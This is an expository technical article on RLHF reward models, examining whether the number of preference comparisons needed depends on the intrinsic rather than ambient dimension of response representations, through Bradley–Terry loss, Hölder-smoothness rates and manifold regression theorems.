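# Does the sample efficiency of reward models depend on the intrinsic dimension of responses?

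## Reward models, preference data and the meaning of dimension

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. It learns to score from human judgments about which of two responses is better. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model scores the responses because training produces too many for people to rate.

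Each preference judgment takes time and money to collect, so it matters in practice how many a reward model needs. The network represents a response as a list of several thousand numbers. If the score could be any smooth function of those numbers, the number of judgments needed in the worst case would grow exponentially with the length of the list, far beyond what people could collect. Yet reward models learn useful scores from tens of thousands to a few million judgments. One possible explanation is that real responses occupy only a low-dimensional part of the available space, and that the dimension of that part determines how fast the model learns.

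### From comparisons to scores

Each data point is a comparison, which consists of one prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the judge preferred. The number of comparisons is $n$. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each pair of responses in a ranking gives one comparison, so a ranking of four gives six comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36. The 33,000 prompts in the training set therefore imply roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. This count overstates how much independent data there is, because comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted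 in a single pass over the data.

Datasets have since grown. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models on 26 million comparisons selected from a pool of 40 million. Human annotators helped curate only the first million or so.

Developers build the network from a language model already trained on large amounts of text. The language model encodes a prompt and response as a vector of hidden activations, called the representation, and its final layer uses that vector to predict the next word. Developers replace this layer with a scalar head, a linear map from the vector to one number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the vector often comes from the position of the end-of-text token. Training then usually adjusts the head and the network beneath it together.

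What connects scores to judgments is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the Bradley–Terry model sets

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two responses have rewards 2.3 and 1.3, the difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 73% of judges prefer the one with the higher reward. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions behind the formula: every response has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between two annotators' biases follows a logistic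 distribution.

Training searches for the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. Writing $y_i^+$ for the preferred response in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ for the other, it minimises the log loss

$$\hat L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

A comparison that the model gets right by a margin of 1 adds 0.31 to the sum, and one that it gets wrong by the same margin adds 1.31. If the model gave every response the same score, each comparison would add 0.69.

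These formulas depend only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no probability, so comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot reveal the constant, however many are collected. This ambiguity does little harm because a term that depends only on the prompt also leaves the best policy in the usual RLHF objective unchanged, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. A policy is a rule for choosing responses, and in RLHF it is the language model being trained. Theorists remove the ambiguity by convention, for example by requiring the rewards for each prompt to average zero.

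### Four measures of success

Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one. The most direct measure of the learned reward's accuracy is the squared error, the average of $(\hat r-r^*)^2$ after both functions are shifted to average zero for each prompt. Most theorems bound this quantity or a closely related one. Researchers can compute this error only in simulations, because they can't observe $r^*$ for real people.

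Excess log loss is the log loss of $\hat r$ on fresh comparisons minus that of $r^*$. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the part of the loss that training can reduce measures how far the predicted preference probabilities are from the true ones, as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same error in a reward difference therefore adds less loss when one response is strongly preferred. If the true difference is 0 and the model predicts 1, the excess loss is 0.12. If the true difference is 5 and the model predicts 6, the excess loss is only 0.0025, because both differences mean that nearly everyone prefers the same response.

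Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model puts in the right order. An error in the estimated reward difference affects accuracy only if it reverses the order of a pair. An error of 0.5 cannot do so when the true difference is 2, but it may when the true difference is 0.2. Sun and colleagues observe that getting the order right is therefore an easier target than getting the probabilities right. Even a perfect reward model cannot reach 100% accuracy when the held-out labels come from individual people who disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If labelers judge independently and follow the same preference probabilities, this agreement rate implies that the highest possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

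Reward scores are used to choose responses, and regret measures how much true reward those choices lose. If a policy picks the response with the highest learned reward for each prompt, its regret is the average true reward of the best response minus that of the response it picked. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds regret by a constant times the cube root of the squared error, so halving the guaranteed regret requires an eightfold reduction in squared error. The bound improves when people clearly prefer the best response to the alternatives for most prompts, and in the extreme case it shrinks in proportion to the squared error.

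"Sample efficiency" can therefore mean different things. If squared error fell as $1/n$, halving it would take twice the data, while halving the regret guarantee could take two to eight times as much. Accuracy might barely change if the pairs still out of order were all close calls. The measures can also differ by more than a constant factor. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct an example with four responses in which the average squared error over the collected comparisons goes to zero, yet the regret of the greedy policy stays at 0.1 or more however large $n$ becomes. This happens because the data hardly cover some responses, so their scores remain noise, and a policy that picks the highest score will sometimes choose one of them. A cautious policy that marks down poorly covered responses avoids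 this problem, and its regret falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Luo and colleagues rule the problem out by assuming that every pair of responses appears often enough in the data.

Accuracy is also an unreliable proxy for the final result. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model if that model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar effect in practice. Its two reward models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, did about equally well on preference pairs, but the larger one gave clearly better results in reinforcement learning. So a curve of accuracy against $n$, often the only evidence a published experiment provides, is indirect evidence about the squared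 error that the theorems describe.

### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

Sun and colleagues explain the difficulty of reward modelling by contrasting it with ranking chatbots in public arenas, which also uses Bradley–Terry models. One arena collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, so each took part in over 26,000 on average and its score could be estimated on its own. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in a single comparison, and the responses the model must score later appear in none. The model has to infer their scores from other responses by comparing representations. If the reward changes smoothly, responses with similar representations should get similar scores. The amount of data this takes depends on how much the representations can differ.

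A language model represents prompts and responses as vectors. The number of coordinates in each vector is the ambient dimension, $D$, which might be 4,096 for a mid-sized model. The representations of real prompts and responses lie on a set within the space of all vectors the model could use, and the number of coordinates needed to describe that set locally is the intrinsic dimension, $d$. The two can differ, as they do for a large sheet of paper hanging in a room and bent into a wave. An ant on the sheet can be located with three coordinates measured from the walls and floor, or with two measured along and across the sheet. The room has dimension three and the sheet has dimension two, and bending the sheet changes neither number.

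The manifold hypothesis is that natural data lie on or near such thin sets. For language models, *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 for the paths that hidden activations follow during reasoning. This figure gives a sense of the gap between $d$ and $D$ that people have in mind, but those paths are not the representations that a reward model scores, and different estimators can give different values.

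The bend in the sheet matters because rotating the axes can make the third coordinate constant only if the sheet is flat. A wavy sheet extends in all three directions however the axes are rotated. Representations can likewise have a low intrinsic dimension and still spread across all 4,096 directions.

### The linear baseline

Whether $d$ can help depends on what the learner assumes about the reward. A parametric method fixes a formula in advance and estimates the unknown numbers in it. The simplest case is the one that Zhu and colleagues analyse. They freeze the representation $\phi(x,y)$, which they take from a pretrained model without its last layer, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, $r^*(x,y)=\langle\theta^*,\phi(x,y)\rangle$. The only unknowns are the $D$ weights. If $\hat\theta$ minimises the log loss, then under mild conditions, with probability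 at least $1-\delta$,

$$(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\;\le\; C\,\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ averages the products of feature differences over the collected comparisons, so the left side is the mean squared error in predicted reward differences on those same comparisons. The constant $C$ does not depend on $n$ or $D$, but it grows steeply with the range of rewards the model allows.

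Squared error therefore falls roughly as $D/n$. With $D$ = 4,096, about 41,000 comparisons bring the ratio to 0.1, and 410,000 bring it to 0.01. Doubling the ambient dimension doubles the data requirement, which is a manageable increase. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional manifold, but their rate does not use this. A linear method can benefit when the features vary in only some directions. Lee and colleagues, who study learners that receive numerical ratings and fit the differences between them, obtain an error proportional to the number of directions in which the features of responses to the same prompt differ. This gives no reduction when the features lie on a curved manifold that extends in every direction, even if the manifold itself has low dimension.

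Accuracy also depends on much more than the ratio $D/n$. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear heads on frozen 4,096-coordinate representations from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. They tested all four heads on the same pairs, which an existing reward model had labelled. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% to 82.2%, even though $D$ and $n$ were the same for every head. They attribute the spread to how well each dataset covers the test comparisons and how large the differences in reward are.

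A nonparametric method assumes no formula for the reward, only that it is smooth, so it has to learn the function region by region. Its guaranteed error falls as a power of $n$ whose exponent shrinks toward zero as the dimension grows, so the geometry could make an enormous difference. Dividing each coordinate into ten intervals produces 100 cells in two dimensions, 1,000 in three and $10^{4096}$ in 4,096. Real reward models fall somewhere between the linear baseline and this nonparametric case. Their head is linear, but training also changes the network that produces the representation, so the score can be a very flexible function of the text.

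The claim that the sample efficiency of reward models depends on the intrinsic dimension of responses can mean two things. The first is that low intrinsic dimension is sufficient for fast learning. If representations lie on a $d$-dimensional set and the reward is smooth, then some method learns at a rate determined by $d$, whatever the ambient dimension $D$. This kind of claim can be proved. *Sample Complexity of Preference-Based Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Networks* (2023), for instance, derives such a rate for estimating the value of a policy from human preferences. The second is that intrinsic dimension sets the speed at which real reward models learn. This is an empirical claim, and a proof of sufficiency does not establish it. If pretraining has already arranged the representation so that the reward is nearly a weighted sum of its coordinates, error will fall roughly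 as $1/n$ whatever $d$ is, and measuring $d$ would be little help in deciding how many comparisons to collect.

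## How the data requirement grows with ambient dimension

The amount of data a nonparametric method needs depends on how smooth the reward is and on how many dimensions it varies in.

### Hölder smoothness

Statisticians usually measure smoothness by the Hölder exponent $\beta$. Suppose that developers have rescaled the representations to lie in the unit cube $[0,1]^D$. For $\beta$ between 0 and 1, a function $f$ is $\beta$-Hölder if there is a constant $K$ such that, for any two points $x$ and $x'$,

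$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le K\,\|x-x'\|^{\beta}.$$

At $\beta=1$, moving a representation by 0.01 changes the reward by at most $0.01K$. At $\beta=1/2$, the same move can change it by up to $0.1K$, so the reward can be much rougher at small scales.

When $\beta$ is above 1, the condition applies to the function's derivatives. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) defines $\lfloor\beta\rfloor$ as the largest integer strictly below $\beta$. All partial derivatives up to order $\lfloor\beta\rfloor$ must exist and be bounded, and those of order $\lfloor\beta\rfloor$ must satisfy the inequality above with exponent $\beta-\lfloor\beta\rfloor$. For example, a function with $\beta=2$ has bounded first derivatives that change at a limited rate. Within a region of width $h$, a polynomial of degree $\lfloor\beta\rfloor$ therefore matches the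 function to within an error of order $h^\beta$.

### Dividing the cube into cells

The classical rate is easiest to derive when each example is a noisy rating of one response. If the representations are spread evenly across the cube and we divide it into cells of side $h$, each of the $h^{-D}$ cells contains about $nh^D$ of the $n$ examples. For $\beta\le 1$, we can estimate the reward in each cell by averaging its ratings.

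This estimate has two sources of error. The reward varies within a cell, by an amount of order $h^\beta$, and the average ignores that variation. This is the bias, and its square is of order $h^{2\beta}$. The ratings are also noisy, and averaging $nh^D$ of them leaves a variance of order $1/(nh^D)$. Together,

$$\text{squared error}\;\approx\; h^{2\beta}+\frac{1}{nh^{D}}.$$

Smaller cells reduce the bias but leave fewer ratings in each cell. The best compromise makes the two terms equal, which happens at $h=n^{-1/(2\beta+D)}$, and the error is then

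$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D)}.$$

With $\beta=1$, $D=2$ and 10,000 ratings, the best cell side length is 0.1, which gives 100 cells with 100 ratings each. Both error terms then equal 0.01. For $\beta$ above 1, the same calculation works if the learner fits a polynomial in each cell instead of an average.

The data requirement still grows with the number of cells when the data are comparisons instead of ratings. If each cell has a single score, a Bradley–Terry model can estimate the scores from comparisons between cells, as it does for chatbots in a public arena. Sun and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that estimating $N$ scores from randomly chosen pairs takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons, which is linear in the number of cells apart from a logarithmic factor.

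A better method cannot improve the exponent either. A hard case is a reward that is flat except for one small bump in each cell, of height about $h^\beta$, pointing up or down. Every choice of directions gives a function smooth enough to belong to the class, and the ratings in one cell carry no information about the bump in another. Telling up from down takes about $h^{-2\beta}$ ratings in that cell. With fewer, no method can reliably determine the direction, and the squared error is of order $h^{2\beta}$. Each cell contains about $nh^D$ ratings, and setting this equal to $h^{-2\beta}$ gives the same side and the same error as before. The classical rate is therefore the minimax rate, the best that any method can guarantee for the hardest function in the class.

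### What the exponent costs

Rearranging the formula and ignoring constants, reaching cells of side $h$ takes $n=h^{-(2\beta+D)}$ examples. With $\beta=1$, a squared error of 0.01 requires $10^{2+D}$ examples, so each extra dimension multiplies the requirement by ten. That is 10,000 examples in two dimensions and a trillion in ten.

When $\beta=1$, halving the error requires $2^{(2+D)/2}$ times as many examples. That is $2^6=64$ times as many for $D=10$ and $2^{2049}$ times as many, a number with 617 digits, for $D=4{,}096$. A million examples reduce the factor $n^{-2/(2+D)}$ to 0.1 when $D=10$ but only to 0.993 when $D=4{,}096$.

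Greater smoothness could in principle compensate for high dimension, since the exponent depends only on the ratio of $\beta$ to $D$. But for squared error to fall as $1/\sqrt n$ in 4,096 dimensions, $\beta$ would have to be 2,048. Even $\beta=3$ requires fitting a quadratic in each cell, and a quadratic in 4,096 variables has about 8.4 million coefficients. Most preference datasets are too small to determine that many, even if the whole cube were a single cell.

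The constants that the calculation ignores also depend on the ambient dimension $D$. *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (Jiao, Shen and colleagues, 2021) notes that many earlier bounds for neural networks contained a factor that grows exponentially with $D$, and replaces it with $D^{2\lfloor\beta\rfloor+\max(\beta,1)}$. The new factor is much smaller, but for $\beta=2$ and $D=4{,}096$ it is still about $3\times10^{14}$.

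### A theorem for reward models

Luo and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for neural networks trained on comparisons. In their setting, each prompt is a point in the cube, and every prompt has the same finite set $A$ of available responses. The $d$ in their paper counts every input coordinate, so it is the ambient dimension $D$.

They assume that true rewards are bounded, that the reward of each response is a $\beta$-Hölder function of the prompt, and that prompts have a probability density on the cube. They also need the coverage condition mentioned earlier, that the comparisons connect the responses well. If annotators compare one of four responses only once, the constant in the error bound grows in proportion to $n$ and cancels any benefit from more data. Comparing every response with one common response avoids this.

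The proof splits the excess log loss into two parts. Stochastic error arises because the learner sees only $n$ comparisons, and it grows with the size of the network. Approximation error arises because no network of a given size can reproduce the true reward exactly, and it shrinks as the network grows. Luo and colleagues keep the width fixed as $n$ grows and let the depth increase roughly in proportion to a number $M$. Leaving out logarithms, the stochastic error is then of order $M/\sqrt n$ and the approximation error of order $M^{-2\beta/D}$. The two match when $M=n^{D/(2D+4\beta)}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is

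$$\|\hat r-r^*\|^2\le C\left(\sqrt{|A|}\,(\lfloor\beta\rfloor+1)^4D^{\lfloor\beta\rfloor+1}(\log n)^2\,n^{-\beta/(D+2\beta)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The left side is the sum of squared errors over all responses, averaged over prompts. The constant $C$ depends on the range of rewards and on how well the comparisons connect the responses.

This setting differs from a real reward model in important ways. The proof gives each response its own sub-network, so nothing learned about one response helps to score a similar one. $D$ counts the coordinates of the prompt, and the responses enter only through their number, $|A|$. A language model can write so many different responses that $\sqrt{|A|}$ would be useless as a factor. The networks are also much deeper than real ones. For $\beta=1$, $D=4{,}096$ and 100,000 comparisons, the depth formula gives more than 70,000 layers, while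 large language models typically have around a hundred or fewer.

The exponent, $\beta/(D+2\beta)$, is half the classical one, which squares the factor by which $n$ must grow for a given reduction in error. With $\beta=1$ and $D=10$, halving the guaranteed squared error takes 4,096 times as many comparisons instead of 64. Without further assumptions, the regret bound is the cube root of the squared-error bound, so halving the guaranteed regret takes $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, times as many comparisons.

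### Where the proof loses half the exponent

The loss appears to come from a loose proof rather than a real weakness of comparisons, because two steps of the argument seem looser than necessary.

One is the stochastic error. Luo and colleagues choose a finite list of networks such that every network in the class is close to one on the list. The length of the shortest such list is called the covering number, and $c$ is its logarithm. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can be from its expected value, limits the gap between measured and true log loss to order $\sqrt{c/n}$ for every network on the list at once. This bound assumes the same uncertainty for all networks, including those that are nearly correct.

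What matters is the difference in loss between the learned reward and the true one. If the two functions are close, this difference is small on almost every comparison, so its average fluctuates little. Bernstein's inequality takes advantage of that. When rewards are bounded, the variance of the difference is at most proportional to the excess loss $e$ itself, and the argument leads to

$$e\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{e\,c}{n}}+\frac{c}{n},$$

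where $\lesssim$ hides constants. An $e$ much larger than $c/n$ would violate this inequality, so the excess loss must be of order $c/n$. With $c=1{,}000$ and $n=100{,}000$, the uniform bound gives 0.1 and the refined one 0.01. Statisticians call this technique localization. Lee and colleagues use it for learners that fit differences between numerical ratings. When the learner chooses from a finite list of candidate reward functions, their bound on squared error falls in proportion to $1/n$ if the number of responses per prompt stays fixed.

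The bound is also loose in the approximation error. Luo and colleagues bound the excess log loss by a constant times the error in the reward. But the true reward minimises the expected loss, so the loss is flat around it and small errors add much less loss than this linear bound allows. For two equally good responses, predicting a reward difference of 1 gives an excess loss of 0.12, while predicting a difference of 0.1 gives 0.00125, about one hundredth as much.

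Fixing both steps squares both terms, giving $M^2/n$ and $M^{-4\beta/D}$. The same $M$ still balances them, and the error becomes $n^{-2\beta/(D+2\beta)}$, the full classical rate. Jiao and colleagues obtain this rate for ordinary regression, with networks whose depth grows in the same way, and Luo and colleagues take their approximation theorem from that paper. The halved exponent therefore seems to come from the method of proof, and the rate for reward heads below supports this.

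### What the simulations test

In simulations accompanying the theorem, Luo and colleagues drew each prompt uniformly from a 10-dimensional cube and gave it two possible responses. One response has reward $2\sin(4\,w^\top\phi(s))$, where $\phi$ takes the sine of each coordinate of the prompt $s$ and $w$ is a random weight vector. The other has the negative of that reward. They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, and repeated each configuration 50 times. The smallest network had 64 parameters and the largest about 20 million.

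Regret fell as networks became wider and deeper, then rose once they were too large, which agrees with the predicted trade-off between approximation and stochastic error. Many different architectures came close to the minimum regret, which suggests that developers don't need to know $\beta$ to choose a workable network.

However, the simulations cannot test the exponent, because they all use dimension 10 and the same number of training comparisons. This includes a second experiment, on label noise, and the appendix, which repeats both experiments with two other reward functions. The simulations therefore provide no evidence on how error depends on the dimension or the number of comparisons.

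The bound is also too loose to predict the errors in these simulations. With $\beta=1$, $D=10$ and 16,384 comparisons, the main term is at least 590 before multiplication by $C$. The true rewards lie between −2 and 2, so a learner that keeps its predictions in that range cannot have a squared error above 32. Assuming a larger $\beta$ loosens the bound further at this sample size, because the power of $D$ grows faster than the rate improves.

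### Reward heads on embeddings

Sun and colleagues analyse a setting closer to practice. A fixed embedding converts each prompt-response pair into a point in $[0,1]^D$, and one small network maps that point to a score. Data on one response therefore helps estimate the scores of similar responses.

Their analysis adapts a classification theorem from *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification* (Bos and Schmidt-Hieber, 2021), which studies how quickly a network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which corresponds to excess log loss, but cap the logarithm of the ratio between true and predicted probability. Without the cap, a network that gives probability zero to an outcome that sometimes happens would have infinite error. They show that this can happen even when every label is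 a fair coin flip.

The rate depends on how often the true preference probabilities are close to zero. If the chance of meeting a probability below $t$ is at most a constant times $t^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then Sun and colleagues' bound falls, apart from logarithms and a factor for network depth, as

$$n^{-(1+\alpha)\beta/((1+\alpha)\beta+D)}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the classical rate, and any problem with bounded rewards falls in this case. For example, if no two rewards differ by more than 5, preference probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model are never below 0.0067. Luo and colleagues also assume bounded rewards, so using comparisons does not by itself force the exponent down to half.

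The table shows what each rate implies when $\beta=1$.

| Result | Error falls as | Data to halve it, $D=10$ | Data to halve it, $D=4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical regression | $n^{-2/(D+2)}$ | 64 times | $2^{2049}$ times |
| Luo and colleagues | $n^{-1/(D+2)}$ | 4,096 times | $2^{4098}$ times |
| Sun and colleagues, $\alpha=0$ | $n^{-1/(D+1)}$ | 2,048 times | $2^{4097}$ times |
| Sun and colleagues, $\alpha=1$ | $n^{-2/(D+2)}$ | 64 times | $2^{2049}$ times |

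Sun and colleagues explain that the rate depends on $D$, even though each comparison involves two embeddings, because the same network scores each embedding separately. A classifier that joined the two into one vector of length $2D$ and learned an arbitrary function of it would have a rate that depends on $2D$. Using the same scoring network for both also guarantees that swapping the responses reverses the predicted preference.

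Converting probabilities back to rewards also increases the error. It multiplies an error in the predicted probability $p$ by about $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 when the responses are evenly matched and about 100 when 99% of judges prefer one of them. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses whose rewards are fairly close.

The theorem also sets the number of nonzero weights in the network. When $\alpha=1$, this number grows as $n^{D/(2\beta+D)}$ up to constants and logarithms, the same as the number of cells in the classical derivation. For a million comparisons in 4,096 dimensions with $\beta=1$, the formula gives about 993,000 weights, or nearly one per comparison, so the network is close to memorising its data.

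### Reading a worst-case bound

The results of Luo et al. and Sun et al. are upper bounds on error. They guarantee a minimum rate of learning for every reward that meets their assumptions, but learning can be faster. The minimax lower bound is more restrictive because it applies to every method. However, it implies only that, when the inputs fill the cube, each method learns slowly on some smooth reward, such as one with independent bumps in all the cells.

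Real reward models do better than this worst case. For $D=4{,}096$ and $\beta=1$, the classical factor at 10,000 comparisons is 0.996, so the theory guarantees almost no progress. Yet the linear heads that Pukdee and colleagues trained on 10,000 comparisons ordered 74% to 82% of test pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. No method could do that if the reward were a worst-case smooth function on inputs spread through the whole cube, so real rewards or responses must have some structure that the assumptions leave out.

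Jiao and colleagues sort the proposed explanations into assumptions about the function and assumptions about the inputs. Schmidt-Hieber assumes that the function is a composition of simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables. A suitable network then learns it at a rate whose exponent does not involve $D$. The reward in Luo and colleagues' simulations has this form because it is the sine of a weighted sum of sines of single coordinates. Good results on it, even in ten dimensions, are therefore weak evidence about general smooth functions.

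Luo and colleagues' theorem assumes that inputs have a probability density on the cube, which excludes inputs whose intrinsic dimension is lower than the cube's. Such inputs lie on a surface with zero volume, and a density gives zero probability to any set with zero volume. If representations lie on such a surface, the theorem does not apply to them, and its exponent does not indicate how many comparisons they require.

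## When intrinsic dimension replaces ambient dimension

Suppose that the representations of real responses lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface inside the $D$-dimensional space. The calculation behind the classical rate then works with $d$ in place of $D$, because only the cells that the surface passes through contain any data. The full argument has five premises:

1. The representations lie on a compact manifold of dimension $d$.
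2. The reward is $\beta$-Hölder along the manifold.
3. The comparisons cover every part of the manifold where the reward model will have to score responses.
4. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and rewards are bounded.
5. The learned reward is the best fit to the comparisons among networks of a suitable size.

### Manifolds, charts and reach

A $d$-dimensional manifold is a set that looks like ordinary $d$-dimensional space near each of its points, as the Earth looks flat to someone standing on it. A chart is a piece of the manifold together with a rule that gives each point in the piece $d$ coordinates. The rule must give different points different coordinates and be continuous in both directions.

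Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks*, illustrate this with the unit sphere. They cover it with six overlapping hemispheres, and the chart for each one drops one of the three coordinates. On the upper hemisphere, $x$ and $y$ are enough to locate a point, but on the whole sphere, a point and its mirror image across the equator share $x$ and $y$. Because a compact manifold is bounded and contains its limit points, a finite number of charts can cover it.

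The reach $\tau$ measures how sharply a manifold bends and how close it comes to touching itself. It is the largest distance such that every point closer than $\tau$ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A unit sphere has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on the surface. A sheet of paper folded so that its two halves lie 2 mm apart has a reach of at most 1 mm.

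Reach matters for rewards because smoothness along the manifold guarantees similar rewards only for responses that are close along it. Two responses on opposite halves of the folded sheet can have almost identical representations and very different rewards. The learner must therefore work at a finer scale when the reach is small.

The manifold premise is easiest to justify for images. *Sample Complexity of Neural Policy Mirror Descent for Policy Optimization* (Xu, Ji et al., 2024) points out that an Atari game screen consists of 100,800 numbers, but the game draws it from a few internal variables, such as the positions and angles of objects. The paper proves that, under this premise, the data needed to learn a good policy depends exponentially on the intrinsic dimension $d$ and not on the ambient dimension $D$. Written responses have no such list of generating variables, so the premise has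 to rest on measurements of their representations.

### From charts to a learning rate

Chen and colleagues prove their theorem for ordinary regression, where the learner sees a noisy rating of each point. They construct a network that can approximate any smooth function on the manifold and then count its weights.

They begin by covering the manifold with balls of radius less than $\tau/2$. Inside each ball, the manifold bends too little to fold back over itself, so projecting that piece onto the tangent space at the ball's centre gives each point a distinct set of $d$ coordinates. The projection is a multiplication by a $D\times d$ matrix, so a single linear layer can compute it. For $D=4{,}096$ and $d=20$, the matrix has 81,920 entries.

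Next, the network determines which charts an input belongs to, since projecting a point with the wrong chart would give misleading coordinates. For each ball, it computes the squared distance from the input to the centre, a sum of $D$ squares, and outputs a number that is 1 if the input is well inside the ball and 0 if it is outside.

Within a chart, the reward is a function of $d$ variables. The network divides the chart into about $h^{-d}$ small cubes of side $h$ and approximates the reward with a polynomial in each, leaving an error of order $h^\beta$. It then multiplies each chart's polynomials by the chart's membership number and adds up the results. The sum uses weights that fade to zero at the edge of each chart, so that overlapping charts are not counted twice.

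To keep the error below $\epsilon$, the cubes need sides of about $\epsilon^{1/\beta}$. Up to a constant, the number of weights is then

$$\epsilon^{-d/\beta}\log\frac1\epsilon \;+\; D\log\frac1\epsilon \;+\; D\log D.$$

The intrinsic dimension is in the exponent. The ambient dimension appears only because the network takes $D$ coordinates as input, and the effect of this is roughly proportional to $D$.

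The rest is the trade-off between bias and variance from the previous section, with $h^{-d}$ cubes in place of $h^{-D}$. It gives a squared error of

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

which Chen and colleagues obtain up to a factor of $\log^3 n$, for $\beta$ above 1.

With $\beta=2$ and $d=20$, the error falls as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as much data, compared with $2^{1025}$ times when the exponent contains $D=4{,}096$. At a million examples, $n^{-1/6}$ is 0.1, while the corresponding factor for $D$ is 0.987. Learning is still slow, since reducing the factor to 0.01 would take a trillion examples. If $\beta$ were 1, even reaching 0.1 would take 100 billion. A dimension of 20 makes learning possible in principle, but doesn't by itself explain why reward models do well with 100,000 comparisons.

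The learner does not need to know the manifold in advance. Chen and colleagues review older results showing that simple methods such as nearest-neighbour averaging also adapt to $d$, at least for functions of limited smoothness. They adapt because, when $n$ points are spread over a $d$-dimensional surface, about $nh^d$ of them lie within distance $h$ of any given point, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. Averaging the nearest ratings therefore benefits from a low $d$ automatically.

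The fifth premise is more demanding than it looks. Chen and colleagues analyse the network that fits the data best among all sparse networks of a certain size, which depends on $d$ and $\beta$. For a million examples, $\beta=2$ and $d=20$, that size is about 100,000 nonzero weights, ignoring constant factors, whereas reward models have billions. Gradient descent may also fail to find the best fit. The theorem covers plain feedforward networks, though Havrilla and Liao have proved a similar result for transformers.

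### Covering without charts

Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, reach the same rate without using charts. They divide the cube $[0,1]^D$ into cells of side $h$ and count the cells needed to cover the data. If this number grows as $h^{-d}$ when $h$ shrinks, the data have Minkowski dimension $d$. The network then needs polynomials only in those cells, rather than in all $h^{-D}$ cells of the cube.

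This works for rough sets as well as smooth manifolds. One of their examples is the Koch curve, a jagged fractal in the plane with a dimension of about 1.26. But they assume the function is smooth across the entire cube, whereas Chen and colleagues need smoothness only along the manifold.

The two theorems also differ in their constants. Nakada and Imaizumi's bound on the number of weights is polynomial in $D$ but includes a factor of $D^d$, which is about $10^{72}$ for $D=4{,}096$ and $d=20$. Chen and colleagues' constant depends on $D$ only through its logarithm, but it also depends on the number of charts. Their bound on that number grows as $1/r^d$, where $r$ is the radius of the balls. Halving the reach therefore multiplies the bound on the number of charts by $2^d$, or about a million when $d=20$.

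These constants are upper bounds and may be very loose. But because of them, the theorems describe how error scales once $n$ is large enough and cannot be used to calculate how many comparisons to collect. The constants are not large by the standards of this literature. The approximation theorem that Sun and colleagues use for reward heads allows a factor of $(D+\beta+1)^{D+3}$ in the number of weights, which has more than 14,000 digits when $D=4{,}096$.

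Nakada and Imaizumi also ran simulations with data on spheres of dimension 4, 16, 64 and 100 inside a 128-dimensional space, training four-layer networks on 100 to 1,000 examples. Error was lower on the lower-dimensional spheres and fell faster for dimensions 4 and 16 than for 64 and 100, which agrees with the direction of the theory.

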